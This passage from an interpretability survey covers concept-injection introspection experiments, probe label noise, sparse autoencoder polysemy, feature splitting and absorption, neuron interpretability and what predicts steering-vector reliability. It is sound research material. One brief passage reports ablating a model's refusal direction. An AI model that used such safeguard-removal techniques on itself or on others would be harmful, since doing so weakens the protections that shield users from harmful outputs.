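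Lindsey also compared 50 words from each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success in every category.

The categories differ in more than concreteness. Lindsey's concrete nouns are mostly everyday objects such as hats, boxes and pencils, while many of the abstract ones carry moral or emotional weight, like "evil" and "dignity". Lindsey suspects emotional weight helps. The 100 words whose average is subtracted are also mostly concrete, such as desks, jackets and gondolas. The vector for an abstract noun therefore includes whatever separates abstract nouns from concrete ones, which may make it stand out more.

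In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts 100 times each and counted how often the model reported an injection, whether or not it named the right concept. The average detection rate was 38%, with no false reports, but the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It detected garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions very often. It never detected irony, karma or scepticism, but it also never detected pillows, silk or mirrors.

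### What separates detected from undetected concepts

Macar and colleagues split the concepts into 242 detected and 258 undetected at a detection rate of 32%, the threshold that made the two groups easiest to tell apart by their vectors. The difference between the groups' mean vectors defines an axis, and concepts' positions along it had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with their detection rates.

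Position on the axis also correlated, at 0.605, with how easily the model can put the concept into words. The researchers measured this "verbalizability" as

$$\max_t \; v_c \cdot W_U[t]$$

where $W_U[t]$ is the vector with which the model scores token $t$ as the next token, and $t$ runs over forms of the concept's name, such as "Bread" and "bread". A high value means that the concept's vector directly raises the score of its own name.

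Verbalizability correlated with the detection rate itself at only 0.367. It also doesn't measure concreteness, since a vector for "justice" can raise the score of "justice" as much as a vector for "garlic" raises the score of "garlic". The 0.605 is therefore not evidence that concrete concepts are easier to detect.

The axis reflects more than concreteness. When Macar and colleagues ran ordinary prompts through the model, prompts about concrete objects were at the "detected" end, but so were those about coding and science. Prompts about abstract concepts were at the other end, along with self-correction and questions about the model's identity. The researchers think the axis reflects something like factual content as opposed to uncertainty.

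Much of what makes a concept detectable also lies outside this axis. Giving detected concepts the axis position of undetected ones lowered their detection rate from 66% to 39%, while keeping their axis position and swapping everything else lowered it to 44%. After the researchers removed the axis, one of the main remaining differences among detected concepts ran from animals to abstract states such as frustration and causality. Steering in either direction along that line could make the model report an injection, so steering towards abstract concepts is not inherently harder to detect.

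The conflict with Lindsey's result may come from the models, the word lists or the definition of success, since Lindsey required the model to name the concept correctly and Macar and colleagues did not. The prompt may also matter, because it is about thoughts and minds, and irony fits that topic better than garlic does. When Macar and colleagues injected irony, Gemma denied any injection but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke, so the vector had plainly influenced the answer. If concepts that fit the topic are harder to detect, garlic should be harder to detect in a conversation about cooking, but neither experiment tested this.

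A low detection rate may also reflect a model's training, not just how well it represents the concept, because chat models often learn to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that drives Gemma's refusals of harmful requests and repeated the test at a lower strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3%.

### Detecting a disturbance without its content

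Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 nouns into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

Even excluding guesses of "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses averaged 4.06 in concreteness ratings, compared with 3.70 for the injected words. Llama's wrong guesses were also more concrete than the injected words, and more common in everyday English.

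This bias affects which words models fall back on, but it doesn't show which injected words they detect best. Unsteered Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald don't break detection rates down by concreteness or frequency, but they list the ten words that each model detected most often. Most are fairly abstract, including "effect", "situation" and "reaction" for Qwen, and "privilege", "balance" and "coincidence" for Llama. This is closer to Lindsey's result than to that of Macar and colleagues, although 20 words are weak evidence.

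Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They argue that the models arrive at the right word only because the steering vector keeps pushing their output towards it, as it would in any other conversation.

The timing of the guesses supports this. With injection at layer 35, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer and its correct ones about 43 words in. If the model had identified the concept when it detected the injection, the correct guesses should have come as early as the wrong ones. When the researchers ended the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 and later, the model mentioned the right concept much less often.

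In another test, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they changed the reply without injecting anything, neither model reported an injection.

Their argument from the wrong guesses is weaker. They reason that if a model had some access to the content, its wrong guesses would be related to that content, and they found no such relation. But their grading instructions counted closely associated words as correct, such as "cold" for "snow", so related guesses could rarely count as wrong.

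Macar and colleagues also found that detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. In Gemma, a group of up to 200 units in the later layers promotes the default answer "No", and an injection has to suppress them before the model reports it. Resetting these units to the values they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers began the answer for the model, so that it only had to name the concept, the same reset lowered its success rate much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

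The content still affects whether detection happens, since the rates in Gemma ranged from 0 to 100%. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, because a model can detect some concepts more readily than others without identifying them.

Some reports of injected thoughts may not involve detection. With injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen also claimed to feel hands 29% of the time, and in 16% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect. But a word's detection rate may partly measure how much its vector increases that tendency.

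### When people disagree about the labels

Abstractness could also hurt detection even when the model represents a concept well, because probes depend on human labels. People are more likely to disagree about whether a text concerns justice than about whether it mentions a hammer.

Suppose that a share $a$ of the texts labelled positive really have the concept, and a share $b$ of those labelled negative do too. If the labelling errors are otherwise unrelated to the detector's scores, then

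$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a - b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, $a - b$ is 0.8. A perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of 0.86. An abstract concept could therefore look harder to detect only because its labels are less accurate.

Random errors in the training labels shorten the difference in means by the same factor, $a - b$, but with enough examples they don't change its direction. A misunderstanding shared by the labellers is more serious because more data won't correct it. If everyone labelling texts about justice looks for courts and punishment, the vector will point towards courts.

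Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, proposes a way to measure how far people share a concept. Participants write short responses to a word, and a language model turns each response into a vector. The word's score is

$$S = 1 - \text{average over pairs of}\ \frac{1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)}{2}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors for two people's responses. If everyone gives the same response, $S$ is 1.

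A low score doesn't always mean that people understand a concept differently. Given the word "bank", one person may write about money and another about rivers, even if they would agree about both meanings. Durstewitz therefore recommends making clear which meaning is intended. Otherwise, abstract words could seem less widely shared just because they have more meanings. Responses are also only indirect evidence of how people would label texts, since two people can associate different things with justice and still agree on which texts are about it.

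### Separating concreteness from its companions

None of these studies varies concreteness while holding both word frequency and the number of meanings fixed. Iaia and colleagues controlled for frequency but not for the number of meanings, and they tested neither detection nor steering. Ghosh and Jiang kept the noun the same but changed its meaning. Macar and colleagues found that a vector's length explained little about how easily it was detected, but they did not use concreteness ratings.

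A better test would use pairs of equally common words with the same number of dictionary meanings, one rated above 4 for concreteness and the other below 2. Researchers would extract and inject all the vectors in the same way, in several conversations. The words need to be equally common because rarity alone can make a concept hard to find, and they need the same number of meanings because a single vector for a word like "bank" may mix several concepts.

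## Words with several meanings and concepts spread over several latents

A polysemous word has several related meanings. "Space", for example, can mean the universe beyond the Earth or a gap between two teeth. A neuron or latent is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. In the image model InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A polysemous word doesn't require a polysemantic latent, because an SAE can have a separate latent for each meaning.

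A search for a word that covers several concepts can return the wrong concept. An SAE can also spread one concept over several latents, so that each latent activates on only some instances of it.

### Testing whether an SAE separates meanings

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs for GPT-2 small on 1,112 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one pair, "space" refers to outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other. For each sentence, the researchers noted which latent was most active at the shared word. Ideally, both sentences would have the same "top latent" if and only if the word has the same meaning in both.

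Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different ones. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that also have the same meaning. None of these scores is enough by itself. An SAE that activates latents at random gets almost perfect specificity, because two sentences rarely share a top latent by chance. An SAE with exactly one latent per word, whatever the meaning, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives

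$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

An SAE can therefore reach a respectable F1 without separating any meanings.

Minegishi and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, newer types designed to reconstruct activations more accurately with few active latents, had lower F1 scores than the older ReLU type. Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onwards, although reconstruction got worse. Accuracy improved with larger dictionaries but levelled off at around 49,000 latents.

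The effect of depth makes sense, since a model can only separate a word's meanings after combining the word with its context. Attention does much of this combining. SAEs trained on the output of attention had the highest specificity within a layer, but a lower F1 than SAEs trained on the residual stream. Attention's output may differ a lot between any two sentences, so the top latent changes even when the meaning doesn't.

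Different top latents for a word's two meanings also don't guarantee that either latent represents the right meaning. For "ball" meaning a formal dance, the top latent most strongly promoted the tokens "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". That latent seems to concern the letters rather than dancing, but the pair still counts as a success because a different latent was most active for the ball used in sports. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning.

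### Searching for "power"

Suppose a researcher wants a latent for political power and searches an SAE's labels for the word "power". The word can also refer to electricity, to an exponent in mathematics or to a person's control over their own life. The SAE might contain these latents:

| Label | Texts that activate the latent | Found by the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of power | Power cuts, power stations, some texts about governments | Yes |
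| Powers and exponents | "Two to the third power" | Yes |
| Personal power | Advice on confidence and self-control | Yes |
| Rulers removing rivals | Coups, purges, cancelled elections | No |

The first latent may be a poor detector of political power, even though its label looks the most promising. If 80 of the 100 texts that activate it are about electricity and 20 are about politics, its precision for political power is only 20%, and a monitor that used it would mostly flag texts about electricity. The last latent is much closer to what the researcher wants, but a keyword search for "power" would miss it because its label doesn't contain the word. Searching by similarity of meaning might find it, but wouldn't reveal that the first label is too vague.

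A better check uses sentences that separate the word from the concept. A latent for political power should be active on "The army dissolved parliament" and inactive on "The power station closed". The same check works for steering vectors. A vector extracted from the prompt "Tell me about power" may represent the model's default meaning of the word or a mixture of several meanings. Even the direction for a single meaning can shift from one context to another.

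In an SAE with 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found a real latent like the vague first one. It responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. An SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on the same model, had separate latents for these. A search for "transform" would therefore give quite different results depending on the SAE's size.

### How one latent becomes several

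When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Of the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco and the largest had eleven. Someone using the largest SAE to look for mentions of San Francisco would have to find and combine all eleven.

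*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that larger dictionaries can combine concepts as well as split them into more basic parts. The researchers compared GPT-2 small SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Others duplicated information it already had, and some of these resembled combinations of several of the smaller SAE's latents.

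The sparsity penalty can explain such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. With nine latents, it could have one for every combination, and a blue square would activate only one. A larger dictionary has room for all nine, and the penalty favours them because fewer are active at once, although "blue square" is a less basic concept than "blue".

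To look for combinations in practice, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

### How a general latent misses specific cases

Splitting is harmless if a researcher knows about all the parts. Feature absorption, a term introduced in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), occurs when a general latent is inactive on an input it should respond to because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent still exists and appears to work.

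Suppose $w_1$ is the direction for animals and $w_2$ is a perpendicular direction for dogs. A text about a cat has the activation $w_1$, and a text about a dog has $w_1 + w_2$. If the SAE's two latents have the directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, both must be active on dogs. If the second latent instead has the direction $w_1 + w_2$, it can reconstruct the dog activation by itself. The first latent can then measure the animal component minus the dog component, which is 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog.

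*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) shows how this lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $\delta$ be the share of $w_1$ that the dog latent takes over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average penalty is then proportional to

$$p_{\text{other}} + p_{\text{dog}}(2 - \delta)$$

where $p_{\text{dog}}$ is the frequency of texts about dogs and $p_{\text{other}}$ that of texts about other animals. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so training favours complete absorption. Requiring the dog latent's direction to have a length of 1 raises its activation to $\sqrt{2}$, but this is still cheaper than two latents at 1.

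After complete absorption, the latents behave as follows.

| Text about | Animal present? | General latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Yes | Active | Inactive |
| A horse | Yes | Active | Inactive |
| A dog | Yes | Inactive | Active |
| A bus | No | Inactive | Inactive |

If 30 of 100 texts about animals are about dogs, the general latent's recall falls from 100% to 70%. Its precision stays at 100%, so a researcher who reads only the texts that activate it will see nothing wrong. A probe for animals would not have this problem, because $w_1$ is still present in every text about a dog.

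Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words, because the correct answers are easy to check. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), they trained a linear probe for a letter, found the latents that best detected it and counted the words those latents missed. They found absorption in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at rates that varied with the SAE's size and sparsity, and they think tuning is unlikely to remove it entirely.

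Peng and colleagues report recall for a similar test on a model that turns texts into vectors. For each of four word beginnings, the table shows the percentage of words on which the latent for words starting with "a" was active.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

The SAE with 2,048 latents had specific latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which detected 78 to 89% of those words. The general latent's recall dropped sharply for only these three groups. In the largest SAE, its recall recovered, although the specific latents were still there.

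The researchers had allowed at most 32 active latents per text in the two smaller SAEs and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the drop disappeared. So in this example, the limit on active latents caused the absorption, not the size of the dictionary. This result is more encouraging than Chanin and colleagues' conclusion about tuning, but the two groups used different kinds of SAE and model.

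### Is there a most basic set of concepts?

If dictionaries of different sizes divide concepts differently, it is unclear which division, if any, the model uses. Peng and colleagues propose a definition of atomic features. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of $M$ directions, using at most $K$ at a time. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions would need at least $2K$ active ones for some texts.

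The theorem doesn't contradict the example of the coloured shapes, where having nine latents means that only one has to be active instead of two, because the example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. One condition is that concepts vary in strength independently. If "blue" and "square" always have the same strengths, a single direction covers every blue square, but if the strengths vary independently, the activations of blue squares fill a plane, and a single direction covers only one line in it. The theorem also requires every combination of concepts to occur, whereas a shape that is entirely red can't also be blue. It is an open question whether language models meet these conditions, even approximately.

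In their tests on real models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents. Many latents therefore persist as the dictionary grows, instead of splitting indefinitely. They may still not be atomic, since a stable latent could be a mixture of concepts that usually occur together.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the basic unit for many concepts is a manifold, such as a curve or curved surface, rather than a direction. They find that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, ages and temperatures along curves, and colours on a curved surface where position reflects hue and lightness. When they moved activations from one day's average to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found much more abrupt changes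 at an early layer of the same model, so it is not settled whether the model uses the positions between the averages.

Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs mostly cover such curves with a poor mixture of broad and narrow latents, many of which overlap. They suggest that SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents partly because there are many equally good ways to cover a curve.

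It would also help to explain why steering with a single latent often works badly. Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1, with the current value at (1, 0) and the target a quarter turn away at (0, 1). A latent for the target has the direction (0, 1). Adding it once gives (1, 1), which is only halfway to the target in angle and already off the circle. Adding it three times gives (1, 3), which is still 18 degrees short of the target and more than three times as far from the centre as it should be. To reach the target, the researcher has to add (−1, 1), which removes the old value as well as adding the new one.

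Peng and colleagues think manifolds are compatible with atomic features, because a few directions whose strengths vary together can trace out a curve. They found small groups of latents that did this for dates and colour codes. On either account, detecting or changing a temperature requires several latents.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which is a block of neurons. Each neuron reads the residual stream, computes one number, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back to the stream. Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that neurons are a poor unit of study because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes neurons this way.

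*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic even in a network with no more concepts than neurons, so superposition, the usual explanation, is not the only one. If two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) across two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the older view. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend an existing job to related cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself",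 which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a researcher who needs a detector for the Titanic alone might still call it polysemantic.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found that most neurons had a single dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task much easier than telling apart two related topics.

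Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in texts about the Gospel writer and also in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. It looks polysemantic if you consider only its inputs, but its output is quite simple. An automatic description based on its inputs doesn't mention "John", so searching the labels for "John" would miss it.

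Neurons may also describe a model's computations nearly as sparsely as SAE latents do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the two are equally sparse. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. This doesn't test the claim that most neurons have one job, but it does mean that a researcher has many more neurons to examine in a larger model.

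Even if nearly every neuron represented only one concept, a concept could still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

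## Concepts whose direction changes with the context

Even a concept with one clear meaning can have different directions in different contexts. To put more numbers into its answers, a model might add dates to a history essay and quantities to a recipe, and these two changes may differ in its activations. A steering vector averaged over both contexts may then work poorly in both.

### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

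Suppose that the activation with a concept minus the activation without it is (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another. The mean of these two difference vectors is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Its cosine similarity with each of them is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.71} \approx 0.71$$

so it points 45 degrees away from both. With ten perpendicular contexts instead of two, the cosine would fall to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32.

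If a concept's difference vectors in two contexts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their mean is zero and can't be used for steering. Real vectors rarely cancel exactly. Differences of (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) have a mean of (0, 0.1), which keeps only the component the two contexts share. If that component makes answers longer, multiplying the mean by ten to get a visible effect will mostly produce longer answers.

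Averaging difference vectors can also help by cancelling differences unrelated to the concept. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters A and B in their multiple-choice data, so the difference between the letters largely cancels in the mean. Random noise averages out too. Suppose that each of 500 difference vectors consists of a shared direction of length 1 and unrelated noise of length 3. Any two have a cosine of only about 0.1, but the noise in their mean shrinks to $3/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.13$, so the mean has a cosine of 0.99 with the shared direction.

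With no noise and two equally common contexts whose directions are perpendicular, the average cosine between examples is much higher, at about 0.5, but the mean fits each context worse. More data will therefore help if low agreement comes from noisy examples, but not if it comes from a direction that changes with the context.

### Agreement and separation as predictors

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will steer. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at a single layer, using 36 multiple-choice datasets like those Tan and colleagues had studied. Steering moved about a third of the test inputs away from the intended behaviour, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

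One useful predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual difference vectors. In the six datasets that steered best, the differences pointed in broadly similar directions. In the six worst, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the steering vector. The other predictor was how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector:

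$$d' = \frac{m^+ - m^-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the two groups' average positions along the vector, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. Higher values of either predictor were associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs that steering moved the wrong way.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The evidence for this is indirect, since noisy examples would also lower both predictors. Braun and colleagues also extracted vectors with seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples and some without. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 with one another, but the seven types steered about equally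 well on average, which complicates the idea that each behaviour has one right direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{variance}^+ + \text{variance}^-}$$

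The numerator is the squared length of the difference in means, and the denominator is the variance within each group, summed over all dimensions. They also tested directional agreement and two more elaborate measures. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are needed to separate the groups with a flat boundary, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the set of difference vectors.

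The table shows how each measure correlated with steerability, the slope that Tan and colleagues had used.

| Measure | Range over the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

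The last column matters most for comparing concepts, because its correlations can't be explained by some layers having both better separation and better steering. But the correlations are less certain than the amount of data suggests, because Bhattarai and Alhanai treated every combination of dataset and layer as a separate observation, even though neighbouring layers have similar activations.

The slope also depends on the vector's length. Doubling the length doubles the push at every steering strength, which makes the slope steeper without improving the direction. Since the signal-to-noise ratio includes the squared length, some of its correlation with steerability may come from length. Length can't explain all of the correlation, because directional agreement ignores the steering vector's length and predicts steerability almost as well.

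To find out what the measures detect, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction and many background directions. The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction. The number of background directions active at once mattered much less. But because these activations had only one true direction, the test shows that the measures can detect noise and leaves open whether they can detect a direction that changes with the context.

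### Why a large gap can steer badly

Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of positive and negative examples and the average trait score after steering. They concluded that researchers can't use simple statistics of a vector to predict how well it will steer.

They measured the gap between the two groups without accounting for the spread within each group or whether the individual differences agreed. A gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups gives a $d'$ of 1, and the groups overlap heavily. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, a smaller gap of 2 gives a $d'$ of 4, and the groups hardly overlap.

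Bhattarai and Alhanai report figures for the same model that support this explanation. On their personality datasets, the squared length of the difference in means had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, almost the same as Bas and Novak's result. Dividing it by the variance raised the correlation to 0.70. The undivided squared length still had some predictive value on these datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.49, and in the Qwen and Gemma models it predicted steerability fairly well.

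Noise can make a vector longer. Suppose the true difference has length 1 and each example adds random noise of length 10. The mean of 20 examples then has a typical length of $\sqrt{1 + 100/20} \approx 2.4$ and a cosine of 0.41 with the true direction. The mean of 200 examples has a typical length of about 1.2 and a cosine of 0.82. Bas and Novak saw this pattern in their data, where adding examples reduced the gap and improved steering.

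The studies also measured success differently. Bas and Novak used a judge's rating of freely written answers, without subtracting the unsteered rating. Their separation measure is also not entirely clear. They first describe it as a difference in activations, but later as a difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples, which would not measure the geometry.

### Concept granularity

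Overall agreement doesn't distinguish noisy examples from a direction that changes with the context. Robertson and colleagues propose a measure that tries to do this, based on their 500 difference vectors per layer (five pairs of instructions times 100 questions). They define a concept's granularity as

$$G = \frac{\text{average cosine between vectors for the same question}}{\text{average cosine between all vectors}}$$

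and average it over layers. If the cosines are 0.6 for the same question and 0.5 overall, the granularity is 1.2. In the example of 500 noisy vectors, both averages are about 0.1, so the granularity is 1. If half of the questions have one direction and half a perpendicular one, with no noise, the averages are 1 and about 0.5, so the granularity is 2. The real values were between 0.73 and 1.30, so no concept was split as sharply as that.

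Across the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best steering score and at 0.44 with the number of trials the search needed to get close to that score. Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in each. The correlation with steering score doesn't seem to come from differences between the models, since the scores that Robertson and colleagues list for each concept give rank correlations of roughly −0.4 to −0.5 within each model.

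The table shows eight of the concepts, with the best score out of 100 in brackets.

| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 0.89 (72.7) | 0.73 (91.3) | 1.00 (84.6) |
| Cryptography | 0.91 (82.8) | 0.74 (90.0) | 1.01 (83.5) |
| Professional tone | 0.96 (92.9) | 0.83 (92.9) | 0.96 (93.5) |
| Apathy | 1.01 (68.7) | 0.82 (74.2) | 1.10 (69.9) |
| Evil | 1.18 (55.3) | 1.02 (79.8) | 1.19 (59.9) |
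| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.20 (61.4) | 1.06 (81.9) | 1.20 (66.1) |
| Darkness | 1.14 (79.1) | 1.09 (87.0) | 1.23 (81.7) |
| Numbers and dates | 1.30 (68.6) | 1.15 (87.8) | 1.21 (78.3) |

Apathy had the lowest score in Gemma 3 27B despite its low granularity, probably more because of the scoring than the vector. When the researchers asked for apathy in the prompt instead, the judge gave the answers only 45.5 out of 100 for coherence, presumably because an apathetic answer barely addresses the question.

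### What a low granularity can hide

A granularity below 1 means that vectors for the same question are less aligned with each other than vectors in general. This is possible because two vectors for the same question always come from different instructions, while vectors for different questions sometimes share an instruction. If each of the five pairs of instructions produced its own direction, perpendicular to the other four, whatever the question, the cosine between vectors for the same question would be 0 and the overall average about 0.2. The granularity would then be 0, and the concept would look extremely stable even though its vectors pointed in five directions.

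This may partly explain why hallucinating scored so low. In Gemma 2 2B, two of its five instruction pairs disagreed with the other three at almost every layer, and excluding them raised its best score by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, where its granularity was lowest, two pairs also differed from the others, but excluding them made steering slightly worse. Researchers should therefore look at agreement within questions as well as the ratio.

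Robertson and colleagues also split up the variation around the mean direction. On average, 42% came from the question and 16% from the instructions. The other 42% came from particular combinations of the two and any noise, which could not be separated because each combination had only one vector. The ranking of concepts by the question's share was fairly similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87, so this dependence on context seems to be largely a property of the concept and how the researchers defined it.

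Attempts to build a better single vector did not remove the problem. In tests on eight concepts, giving less weight to inconsistent instructions changed the score by 0.1 points on average, and dropping the worst instruction pair lowered it by 0.7 points. Steering along the main direction in which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8 points, because that direction was nearly perpendicular to the concept's direction.

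### Are abstract concepts more stable?

Robertson and colleagues interpret their ranking as separating specific concepts, which have high granularity and steer badly, from abstract ones, which have low granularity and steer well. This interpretation fits the Golden Gate Bridge and a professional tone, but not cryptography, which they define as frequent mentions of encryption, blockchain and ciphertexts, or evil, which they define by its motives and aims. Their 20 concepts did not include deception, which takes several forms.

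Research on single words seems to suggest the opposite. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that asked about, for example, the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They measured how the activation at the word moved from the neutral prompt to each of the others. The most common direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation, so the same change of context moved different words in quite different ways. In four models, words rated more concrete deviated less from the average movement, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41.

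Hu and colleagues take this to mean that abstract words vary more from one context to another. But their measure compares a word's movement with the average movement of all words in the same context, so an abstract word could move in an unusual direction and still move that way in every context. They also studied the shift that a context causes in a word, while Robertson and colleagues studied the shift that a concept causes in an answer. So the two results don't contradict each other, and neither shows that concrete or abstract concepts in general have more stable directions.

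### Steering by cluster

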